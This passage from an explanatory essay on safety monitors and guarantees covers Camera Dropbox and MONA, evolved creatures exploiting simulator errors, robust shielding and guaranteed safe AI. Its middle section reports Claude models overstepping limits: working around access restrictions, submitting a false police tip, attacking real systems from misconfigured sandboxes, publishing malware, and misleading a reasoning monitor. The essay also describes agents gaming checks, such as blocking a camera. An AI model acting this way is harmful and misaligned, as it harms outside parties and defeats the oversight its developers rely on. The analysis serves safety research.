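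|---|---|---|---|
| Car in CARLA, Terrosi and colleagues | No | Five stages of one driver, all trained without the monitor | Coverage loss |
| Drone breaking unprotected limits, Kushwaha and Biron | Yes | Same algorithm without the filter | Accident |
| Running robots with a fixed margin, Kushwaha and Biron | Yes | A margin that adapts, but no reference policy | Possible exploitation |
| Balancing a bar, Ro and colleagues | Yes | Training with and without the safety estimator | Accident |
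| Pulling out a block, Seo and colleagues | No | Same policy with different filters | Accident |
| Tilting a bottle, Kim and colleagues | No | Filters with and without touch | Accident |
| Vehicle on a hot plate, Kim and colleagues | Yes, but only the backup policy | Same training with heat visible | Exploitation |

Only the hot-plate simulation provides clear evidence of exploitation, and the policy responsible was part of the monitor. The experiments with running robots and with Zhang and colleagues' moving point lack the reference policy needed to establish whether exploitation occurred. The docking study by Hamilton and colleagues is evidence of reliance. No case in the table shows targeting, since none of the experimenters moved a gap and checked whether an already trained policy followed it.

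These numbers are a poor guide to how often exploitation would occur in practice. Three of the seven policies never trained with the monitor and could not have learned from its decisions. A small extension of Terrosi and colleagues' design could test for exploitation. An experimenter could continue training one copy of the stage 2 driver with the monitor on and another with it off, then compare how often each gets into situations the monitor cannot handle. Repeating the training without the reward advantage of those situations would show whether the reward was the cause.

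## Cases from specification gaming

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective or a check while defeating its purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, compares it to scientists publishing many low-quality papers because their careers depend on publishing. Research on specification gaming offers clearer examples of exploitation than the experiments with monitored cars and drones, partly because the systems were often trained directly against the check they defeated.

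Many examples of specification gaming are of little use for understanding monitors, because the check accurately measured the wrong thing. For instance, a count of a scientist's papers can be correct and still be the wrong measure of their work. The relevant examples are those in which the check depended on a model of the environment that left something out, such as an obstacle in front of a camera or an open internet connection.

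### A camera that the agent can block

Camera Dropbox is a simulated world on a four-by-four grid. An agent has up to 50 steps, and its designers want it to make only one delivery. A camera monitors the agent, and a penalty discourages a second delivery. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then score twice without the penalty.

The penalty works only if the camera has a clear view, so the gap is the set of states in which the box blocks that view. The agent has to use some of its 50 steps to create this gap, whereas in the wet-lane example the water is already on the road when the car arrives.

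Ordinary reinforcement learning reliably finds this strategy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, compares it with a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which is meant to prevent such strategies. Under MONA, an overseer gives each action an approval score A, and from each step t the agent maximizes the expected value of

A(sₜ, aₜ) + γA(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + γ^(h−1) A(sₜ₊ₕ₋₁, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁),

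where s is the state, a is the action and h is the number of steps that the agent takes into account. If h is 1, only the approval for the present action counts. Blocking the camera pays off later, when the agent scores again, so a one-step agent has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves of the blocking itself. The overseer does look further ahead, which lets the agent learn useful actions that also pay off only later.

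| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed the camera | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data that the original MONA researchers released. Heath confirmed the contrast from those data but did not repeat the full training runs.

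The contrast is good evidence of exploitation. Both agents could block the camera during training, but only the one that could gain from a second score learned to do so. The comparison isn't perfect, since MONA changes both the reward and how far ahead the agent looks. The designers also built the environment to contain this strategy, so the 91.5 per cent figure doesn't show how often agents would find such a strategy elsewhere.

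Heath's new experiments replaced a trusted overseer's exact approval scores with learned ones. Each learned score was one classifier's estimate of the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, minus a second classifier's estimate of the probability that it belonged to hacking. The best agent never gamed the camera, but it also failed to do the task in 88 per cent of cases. It had trained for roughly 1/650 as many steps as the original agents, and most of the results come from a single random seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The zero in the last column is therefore very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

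Longer training could make the agent more capable or bring the hacking back. The original MONA paper conjectured that the method becomes less safe as approval depends more on the outcomes the agent achieves, until it amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. The gap would also reappear in the approval scores if an overseer judged those outcomes from the camera's recordings, because a blocked camera would mislead the overseer as well.

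### Creatures that exploited simulated physics

Controllers developed in a simulator depend on its model of physics, which determines what each movement achieves. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected stories from researchers who use evolution as a design method. A program scores a population of designs, keeps the best, varies them at random and repeats. In several of the stories, designs scored well because of an error in the simulator.

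In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, and in one experiment he selected them for fast swimming. The simulator calculated motion in short time steps using the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. This works well for ordinary movements, but some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so quickly that the approximation errors accumulated and gave them free energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

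A frictionless spring shows why fast movements are a problem. The spring's energy should stay constant, but at each time step the Euler method multiplies it by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a millisecond, a spring that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy every second. If it swings ten times a second, its energy grows about 51-fold every second. An engineer who tested such a simulator only on slow movements would find it fairly accurate, but selection for speed favours exactly the movements it gets wrong.

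Another case is closer to the failure of a safety monitor. Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design control software for the cable system that stops a plane landing on an aircraft carrier. A good design had to stop the plane without putting too much force on it or its pilot. Designs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the calculated value rolled over to zero, just as a counter that can hold values from 0 to 65,535 records 65,536 as 0. As a result, some of the most dangerous landings received the best safety scores.

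Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often evolution finds such errors. But the individual cases are convincing examples of exploitation, because the errors raised the scores and the program selected designs by score. Sims's creatures had also exploited an error in the collision code to throw themselves into the air. After Sims fixed the errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that did not violate the laws of physics.

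These errors would have been easy to notice outside the simulator. A real swimmer would gain nothing by twitching, so a single trial in water would expose the mistake. A monitor's error can go unnoticed for much longer because a policy can earn real reward inside a gap in the monitor's model, as the driver in the wet lane does.

### Claude's unintended actions on websites

Language-model agents can browse websites, run programs and use other software tools, usually under restrictions that their developers set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models:

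- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting around limits in the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

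The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). One page mentioned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model used the form to report seeing someone who matched the perpetrator's description, although the website gave none. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

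This resembles a specification error, because the list of prohibited actions covered the harms its writers had thought of but didn't mention submitting a form that could mislead a murder investigation. The list did prohibit "destructive" actions, which could reasonably include a false tip, but the model had to recognise this itself, and no separate monitor stopped the submission.

The tip is also weak evidence of specification gaming. The model was performing random tasks on web pages, where filling in a form is ordinary. Nothing suggests that it gained more from choosing a police form than it would have from a harmless one.

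The cases involving restricted data and the fetching tool look more like gaming, because the models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Blocking one route to data protects it only if no other route exists, and the people who designed the restrictions may not have known about the other routes. Anthropic left out some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected organizations' systems, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the designers assumed in each case.

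### Sandboxes with an open connection

A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which developers can test a model without affecting outside systems. Its safety depends on the assumption that it is closed. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on a search of recent internal evaluations. The company found no model that had broken through its sandbox's boundary, but it did find that models had made use of errors in how people had set up the sandboxes. None of these cases compromised an outside system.

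More serious incidents occurred in security evaluations built by an outside partner. Anthropic examined four of them in a September assessment. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In seven runs, models attacked real systems while trying to solve exercises that were supposed to be simulated. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

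The test was designed on a false assumption about the open connection, and the instructions passed that assumption on to the models. If the assumption fully explained their behaviour, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points within the incident, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm more often, but its behaviour didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

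The incidents also revealed a gap in an Anthropic monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the danger because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the actions were harmless. In effect, the monitor relied on the policy it was checking for its description of the environment. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, so the model may not have intended to mislead the monitor. Other monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

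In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. A mistaken belief that it was in a sealed sandbox therefore can't explain all of the model's harmful behaviour.

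In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most likely of the models it tested to leave a sandbox or act against outside parties. In November, it reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

The harm from a weak sandbox therefore depends on the policy inside it. A developer who tested one only with a cautious model might conclude that its weaknesses rarely matter, just as Kushwaha and Biron's safety margin looked adequate on the policy that collected their data. It is also hard to tell whether the improvement in Mythos 5.2 would carry over to real use. Readings of its internal states suggest that it treats a situation as a test more often than other recent Claude models do, and, as cheema argues in *Anthropic should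 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic has published little about how this awareness changes its behaviour.

### Did training teach Claude to use the gaps?

The camera-blocking agent and the evolved creatures developed their behavior under the check they defeated. The public record doesn't settle whether the same is true of Claude. A model that uses an open connection may be doing something the monitor's model of the environment doesn't cover, but that alone is not exploitation.

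The September assessment comes closest to an answer. Anthropic searched its models' training for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. It found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its training tasks do not directly encourage biased reasoning.

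This is some evidence against the simplest account, in which training rewarded the models for ignoring signs that a target was real. But the assessment also found recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Training on many difficult tasks could strengthen that habit if persistence usually earned reward, even if no task involved a faulty sandbox. Anthropic has not shown that this happened, although it says it has renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

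Comparing Claude models can't answer the question, because the models differ in much more than their exposure to a particular restriction. In a simulated replication of the worst incident, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement. A better comparison would put successive copies from a single training run into the same weakened sandbox, as Terrosi and colleagues did when they tested successive copies of their simulated driver on the same roads. If later copies used the weaknesses more often, the developer could repeat the training without rewarding that behaviour.

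### Comparison with physical controllers

The conditions for exploitation and the distinction between model errors and specification errors are the same for a language model as for a car. Overlooking a connection in a sandbox is a model error, like using the wrong friction value. Writing instructions that don't cover forms is a specification error, like writing a rule that doesn't cover cyclists.

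Safety margins are much harder to apply to a list of prohibited actions than to a braking monitor. The braking monitor works with distances and speeds, so an engineer who doubts the friction value can make the car brake earlier. A list of prohibited actions has no comparable scale, and stricter limits on purchases or logins would not have prevented the false tip. The nearest equivalent to a wider margin is to permit only listed actions, which would also block many harmless ones. As a broader precaution after the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

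The policy may also have more influence over the monitor's information. The driver in the wet lane can choose where to drive but can't change the friction value in the monitor's model. The agent in Camera Dropbox, however, can block the sensor, and Mythos 5 produced the text that misled the monitor reading its reasoning. Some physical systems are also vulnerable, since a robot arm could move in front of its own camera. But a monitor that reads a policy's explanations is especially vulnerable, and needs independent information about whether the environment is real.

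Finally, a language model can apply a general habit to a gap it never encountered in training. Closing the wet lane would stop a driver that had learned to prefer it, but if a language model has learned to work around obstacles in general, fixing one sandbox leaves that habit in place. That makes it more important to find out what the model learned in training, which outsiders can rarely do without the developer's help. For the four security incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organization, access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

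## Bounding model error for every policy an agent could adopt

Kushwaha and Biron's certificate covers one frozen policy and no longer holds once that policy is trained further. A stronger guarantee would cover every policy the monitor approves, including one that training has pushed towards the monitor's mistakes. The usual way to get this guarantee is to replace the monitor's single model of the environment with a set of models, and to permit only behaviour that is safe in all of them. If the real environment is in the set, no approved policy can break the safety rule more often than the engineer allowed, however much training it has had.

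A robust Markov decision process formalizes this idea. It has a set of probabilities for each possible next state, where an ordinary Markov decision process has only one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats the robust process as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary adversary chooses probabilities from the sets, anew at every step. If the wind displaces a delivery drone between 3 and 8 per cent of the time, the adversary will use 8 per cent whenever the drone is next to a building, and the shield must still keep the drone safe.

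### Intervals from samples

The sets come from counts. For each state and action, the engineer collects samples of what happened next and applies the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of turning a count into a range for an unknown probability. The range misses the true value with a probability of at most τ. If an outcome never appeared in N samples, its range runs from zero to

1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

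Suppose that braking never failed in 1,000 samples. At 95 per cent confidence, τ is 0.05 and the upper limit is about 0.37 per cent. That may sound low, but the adversary can use it at every step. Over 200 steps, the probability of at least one failure is then

1 − (1 − 0.0037)^200,

or about 52 per cent. So a perfect record in 1,000 trials can't support even a modest guarantee about a trip of 200 steps.

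The ranges have to be wider when many of them must hold at once. If there are ψ ranges and each fails to contain the true value with probability τ, the probability that all of them hold is at least 1 − ψτ. One of the test environments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a grid of 225 cells with five actions, which makes 225 × 225 × 5, or 253,125, conceivable transitions. For 95 per cent confidence overall, τ has to be about two in ten million. A transition that never appeared in 1,000 samples could then have a probability as high as 1.6 per cent. With 20,000 samples the limit falls to 0.08 per cent, which compounds to a 15 per cent chance over 200 steps.

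### Events that never appeared

More samples lower these limits but never bring them to zero. Ruling out a transition completely requires an assumption. The engineer can either supply a list of the possible transitions, which is easy for a small grid but hard for a road, or assume that every possible transition has at least a minimum probability, p_min.

If the outcomes already observed must account for more than 1 − p_min of the probability, no other outcome is possible, because it would need a probability of at least p_min. For a braking manoeuvre that has always succeeded, and a p_min of 1 per cent, 368 samples are enough to rule out failure at 95 per cent confidence for that one estimate. The shield may then treat a braking failure as impossible, and the 52 per cent disappears. With a p_min of 0.1 per cent, the same conclusion takes 3,688 samples.

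All of this depends on p_min being right. Suppose the engineer assumes 1 per cent, but braking fails once in 1,000 attempts. There is a 69 per cent chance that 368 samples contain no failure, in which case the shield would treat failure as impossible. A policy that relied on braking at each of 200 steps would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure. A minimum probability is plausible in a simulator, where somebody chose the probabilities, but nobody knows of one for mechanical faults or pedestrian behaviour.

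### The worst-case risk and the violation budget

Once the sets are in place, a program calculates β(s), the worst-case risk of breaking the rule from each state s. The risk is 1 in states where the agent has already broken the rule. Everywhere else,

β(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P in the set for (s, a) of Σ P(s′) β(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent picks the action with the lowest risk after the adversary has picked the most harmful probabilities for each action. The program applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

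A shield that only checked this number could let an agent take a 10 per cent risk four times, as the simplest probabilistic shields do. The robust shield prevents this with a violation budget, a record of how much risk the agent may still run. The budget starts at the permitted risk p. Before each action, the shield assigns every possible next state a budget no lower than β at that state. The worst-case average of these new budgets must not exceed the current budget.

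With a budget of 0.1, the agent can take that 10 per cent risk only once. Disaster has a risk of 1, so it needs a budget of 1. Taking the risky action once uses 0.1 × 1, the whole budget, which leaves zero for the other 90 per cent of cases. In those cases the agent must choose harmless actions from then on, so its total risk stays at 10 per cent instead of reaching 34 per cent.

Uncertainty uses up the budget faster. If the risky action had a known 0.1 probability of disaster, an agent with a budget of 0.2 could take it twice, for a total risk of 19 per cent. If the engineer knew only that the probability was between 0.05 and 0.15, the shield would have to assume 0.15. One risky action would then leave a budget of (0.2 − 0.15)/0.85, or about 0.06. Because the shield permits random choices between actions, the agent could still take a second risky action, but only with some probability.

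### What the theorem needs

The soundness theorem states that every policy that complies with the shield breaks the rule with probability at most p in the real environment. It has three main premises:

- The real transition probabilities lie inside the sets.
- Real states that look the same to the monitor are interchangeable for safety. They have the same safety labels and the same available actions, and each action has the same possible probabilities of leading to each of the monitor's states.
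- The worst-case risk at the start is no higher than p.

When the sets come from samples, the guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges.

Like the guarantee for an absolute shield, this one doesn't depend on how the agent learned its policy, so it also covers a policy that exploits the monitor's errors. A single large error anywhere can shrink the safe horizon to two steps, but this guarantee uses a separate set for each state and action, so a poorly understood part of the environment mainly restricts the agent near that part.

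A companion result shows that the shield allows every policy that is safe in all the models, so any reward the agent gives up is due to the width of the sets, not to the shield being stricter than necessary. When the monitor works with a simplified state, extending this result to the full environment requires a further assumption, not needed for the soundness theorem, that the monitor's history of states and actions determines the real history.

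### Tests in three environments

The researchers tested the method in two versions of each of three simulated environments.

| Task | Safety rule | Permitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use fast delivery at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
| Gridworld | Never enter a bomb cell | 50% |
| Gridworld, variant | After a bomb, reach a medic cell within ten steps and stay there for the next one | 1% |
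| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 5% |
| Pacman, slippery | Never meet the ghost | 50% |

The experiments compared shields built from the true probabilities, from point estimates, and from ranges. A point estimate is a transition's frequency in the samples, which the shield treats as exact. The range-based shields used either a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability. All the shields except the one with the true probabilities learned from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action.

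With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shields often missed the safety threshold, even though agents trained behind them often earned a high reward. An action with a true risk of 5 per cent has a 36 per cent chance of causing no harm in 20 samples, so a shield that estimates thousands of probabilities will almost certainly underestimate some risks. Training will favour an action whose risk is underestimated if it earns a high reward. Exploitation would produce this combination of high reward and too many violations, but the experiments had no reference policy behind the same shields, so they can't show how much of the harm came from training.

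The range-based shields met the threshold throughout. With few samples, they were very cautious and the agents earned less reward, but as the samples increased, the results came close to those obtained with the true probabilities. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples produced ranges so wide that no behaviour met the limit in the worst case, so there was no shield to test.

The measured safety rates are less convincing than the proof. Each rate came from three training runs, with 15 episodes per run. A Pacman agent with a 10 per cent risk of meeting the ghost in each episode, twice the limit, would still have about a one in five chance of avoiding it for 15 episodes. Four of the six tasks also permitted a 50 per cent risk, which would be unacceptable for a car.

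The tests also favored the method by making gaps in the monitor's model less likely. The researchers could sample every action in every state from a simulator, including the dangerous ones, and the features they left out of the model were irrelevant to safety. In Pacman, the monitor tracked only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, and ignored the coins, which have up to 2²⁸ possible arrangements. This reduced the problem to 4,624 states without reducing safety, because coins don't affect how the ghost moves.

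### A variable missing from the data

Water on the road is different from coins. Suppose that emergency braking fails to stop the car in time 40 per cent of the time on a wet road and never on a dry one. The monitor's state still omits the road surface, and 5 per cent of the samples come from wet road. The failure rate in the data is

0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02,

or 2 per cent. With 20,000 samples, the range at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 1.8 to 2.2 per cent. A policy that always takes the wet lane fails 40 per cent of the time.

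The range is accurate for the mixture of roads in the data, and collecting more samples from the same mixture would only make it narrower. But the mixture depends on the driver, and training changes the driver. If a share w of a policy's emergency braking happens on wet road, its failure rate is 0.4 × w. That is 2 per cent for the driver that collected the data and 36 per cent for one that does 90 per cent of its emergency braking in the wet lane.

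This violates the theorem's premise that states which look the same to the monitor are interchangeable. The probability of failure is 0.4 from a wet state and 0 from a dry state with the same distance and speed, so there is no single true probability for the range to contain. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this monitor.

The engineer can fix this with a set that covers both surfaces, allowing any failure probability from 0 to 40 per cent. The guarantee then holds even for a policy that stays in the wet lane, because the adversary can choose 40 per cent every time. However, the shield also treats every dry road as if it might be wet, so with a permitted risk of 5 per cent the car could never get into a position where it depended on this manoeuvre. A road-surface sensor would restrict the car less, because the monitor could then use one estimate for wet states and another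 for dry ones.

Both repairs require someone to think of water on the road. Nobody can calculate the 40 per cent failure rate from the data unless the road surface was recorded. An engineer who knows only the overall failure rate of 2 per cent can't rule out a rare kind of road on which the brakes always fail. If a hidden condition is present in a share q of the samples and causes all the failures, the failure rate under that condition is 0.02/q, which is 40 per cent when q is 5 per cent and 100 per cent when q is 2 per cent.

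### Worst-case models written by hand

Some researchers specify the limits of what the environment can do instead of estimating probabilities. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that lists the possible next states for every state and action. The only requirement is that the list include every next state that could occur in the real environment.

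Revel pairs a neural network with a simple controller. A program proves that the simple controller can keep the agent inside a safe region whatever the environment does, as long as the model allows it. The network may take any action whose possible next states all lie in that region, and otherwise the simple controller acts. The program never has to verify the network, which would be far too slow to do repeatedly during training. From time to time, Revel retrains the simple controller to imitate the network and proves it safe again, so the monitor gets less restrictive as the network improves.

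A worst-case model can be much simpler than a realistic one. For example, to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, a monitor needs limits on how hard the two cars can brake and accelerate, but not a prediction of what the other driver will do. Such limits can come from physics, even for events that never occurred in any sample. In the wet-lane example, a model that allows any friction coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8 covers both lanes without an estimate of how often anyone drives on a wet road.

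Anderson and colleagues wrote models of this kind for ten simulated control tasks. They compared Revel with DDPG, an ordinary learning algorithm penalized for violations, and CPO, an algorithm designed for safe learning. Each of these broke the safety rule during training on eight of the ten tasks. On a pendulum task, CPO broke it an average of 9,906 times per run. Revel performed as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks, so the guarantee often did little harm to performance, at least where a researcher could write the model from known equations. However, on the eight tasks with the harder safety proofs, updating the monitor took an average of 87 per cent of Revel's training time.

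The model stayed fixed throughout training, which Anderson and colleagues consider a limitation. They also warn that users may believe a system is safe even though they have described its environment inadequately. For example, a model that assumes a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8 excludes ice, but the safety proof would still succeed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general. In the proposal, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The paper calls for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

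"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Opaque simulators trained on data are near the bottom. Higher up are causal models fully checked by human experts, and above those are models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. For people, who are too complicated to predict, the paper suggests listing possible behaviours without assigning probabilities and proving safety for each one. Könighofer and colleagues did this on a small scale by allowing for every move a hostile drone could make.

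The main objection is that nobody can show that an open-ended environment lies inside the set. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because its advocates still have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, and would prefer to spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Moving the problem can still be worthwhile, because an engineer can check a claim about a car's maximum braking force more easily than a claim about everything a neural network might do, and the claim about braking stays true when the network changes. It is hard to find a set that contains the environment's true behavior but is still narrow enough to permit useful actions. A model in which anything can happen always contains the true behavior, but a monitor that relied on it would have to forbid every action.

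Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model, one of which is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an ε of 0.1 per cent, that is 82 per cent over 200 steps. But ε has to hold for the states that the policy actually visits. An average over old data is not enough, for the same reason that the 2 per cent failure rate is a poor guide to the risk for the driver in the wet lane.

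They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would be evidence that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing for the failures discussed so far. The wet-lane driver can benefit from the monitor's error without any information about friction, and an agent generally needs to predict its own success much more accurately than the harm it causes along the way.

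Their broadest reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it is an advantage over a test suite whose assumptions nobody has written down, but making assumptions explicit doesn't show that they hold.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. Ammann suggests that one could guarantee a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which wouldn't require simulating a whole body. This check errs on the side of caution, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it covers only the routes to harm that the model includes.

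Another of Ammann's examples supports the critics more than the proposal. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. As Ammann notes, the simplification has no certified error bound. Success at the task shows that a model predicts well where the policy usually operates, but a guarantee requires more than that.

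In a comment on Ammann's post, a critic, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. The critic also complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but to general AI to show that it is important. Ammann had already conceded part of this in the post by recommending the approach for electrical grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

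Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, thinks engineers should design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to prove that existing ones are safe. For machines that make DNA, Omohundro would have a biosafety board approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to establish that the machine can't make anything else. This replaces a question about human biology with a much easier one about a machine, although the board still has to get the list right.

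A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepted that designers can prove a good deal about a program's own behaviour, such as that it will never run two motors against each other. But the commenter objected that a program might still send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and that no proof checker contains the code of every system the program might reach. The developer could isolate the program from other systems, but then it couldn't do much of its work. Isolation can also fail, as it did when Claude models in misconfigured sandboxes attacked real systems.

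Better AI helps with other parts of the work but doesn't remove this difficulty. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* revised the plan for a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme has shifted towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It has also moved £18 million from training models to building tools for large-scale formal verification. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to check.

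Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's environment is largely software, much of which engineers can describe exactly. The argument for worst-case guarantees is strong in such domains and in physical systems with well-understood limits. For an agent that talks to people and uses the open internet, nobody has yet produced a set of models that plausibly contains the environment and still lets the agent work.

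### When safe and unsafe states look the same

Advocates of guaranteed safety also propose checking the model against incoming data during operation and switching to a trusted backup when the two disagree. The same critic objected that this would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the model, so it still makes sense to check the model. The more serious problem is that the disagreement has to show up in the monitor's measurements while there is still time to act. In the wet lane, it shows up only when the brakes come on, which is too late.

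Until then, the monitor cannot tell the two lanes apart, however much its calculations improve. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves for mobile networks that when a safe and an unsafe course of events can produce the same measurements, every monitor that relies on those measurements must either interrupt the safe one or miss the unsafe one. The wet lane has no attacker, but the water has the same effect as an attack.

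A low error rate in tests doesn't bound the error for every policy. Suppose a monitor approves both lanes and tests find it wrong in only one case out of 1,000. That figure depends on how often the test drivers were in the wet lane while someone was on the crossing. A policy that seeks out the wet lane can make the same monitor wrong in most of the cases that matter.

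## Bounding model error from data while the policy changes

A worst-case set covers every policy, but it makes a monitor cautious wherever engineers lack knowledge. Engineers can instead measure how wrong the monitor's model is on recorded trips and add a margin of about that size. This margin can be much smaller than a worst-case one because it only has to cover errors that occur in practice. But the policy affects which errors occur, and training changes the policy.

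A new policy can invalidate an old measurement of model error by visiting different situations, as the driver trained into the wet lane does. It can also change how the rest of the environment behaves. A pedestrian who would step out in front of a slow car may wait for one that is accelerating, so recordings made with a timid driver are a poor guide to how pedestrians will behave around a bold one. Both can happen without any change to the monitor's model. The margin in Kushwaha and Biron's drone filter covered 95 per cent of errors under the policy that collected its data, but on one task it covered a median of 31 per cent under other policies.

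### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction is a standard method for turning recorded errors into a margin. It needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and it works even with a poor model. For the braking monitor, an engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Choose α, the share of emergency stops on which the margin may be too small. Here it is 10 per cent.
2. Record N stops that played no part in building the model. Here N is 19.
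3. Give each stop a score, which is the distance the car needed minus the distance the monitor predicted.
4. Sort the scores and take the one in position k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18.
5. Add that score to every future prediction.

Suppose 18 of the stops were on dry road, with scores from 0 to 3.7 metres, and one was on wet road, with a score of 25.5 metres. The 18th smallest score is 3.7 metres, so the monitor will now start braking 29.2 metres from an occupied crossing instead of 25.5.

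If every ordering of the next stop and the 19 recorded ones is equally likely, the next stop's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The margin is large enough if that score is among the 18 smallest. This has a probability of 18/20, which gives the 90 per cent guarantee. With fewer than nine recorded stops, k would be larger than N and the method would return an infinite margin. An α of 1 per cent needs at least 99 stops for a finite margin.

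The 90 per cent is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives too small a margin. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version that limits the chance of an unlucky set to δ. With 1,000 recordings and a δ of 5 per cent, this version sets the margin at the 939th smallest score instead of the ordinary rule's 901st.

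### Where exchangeability fails

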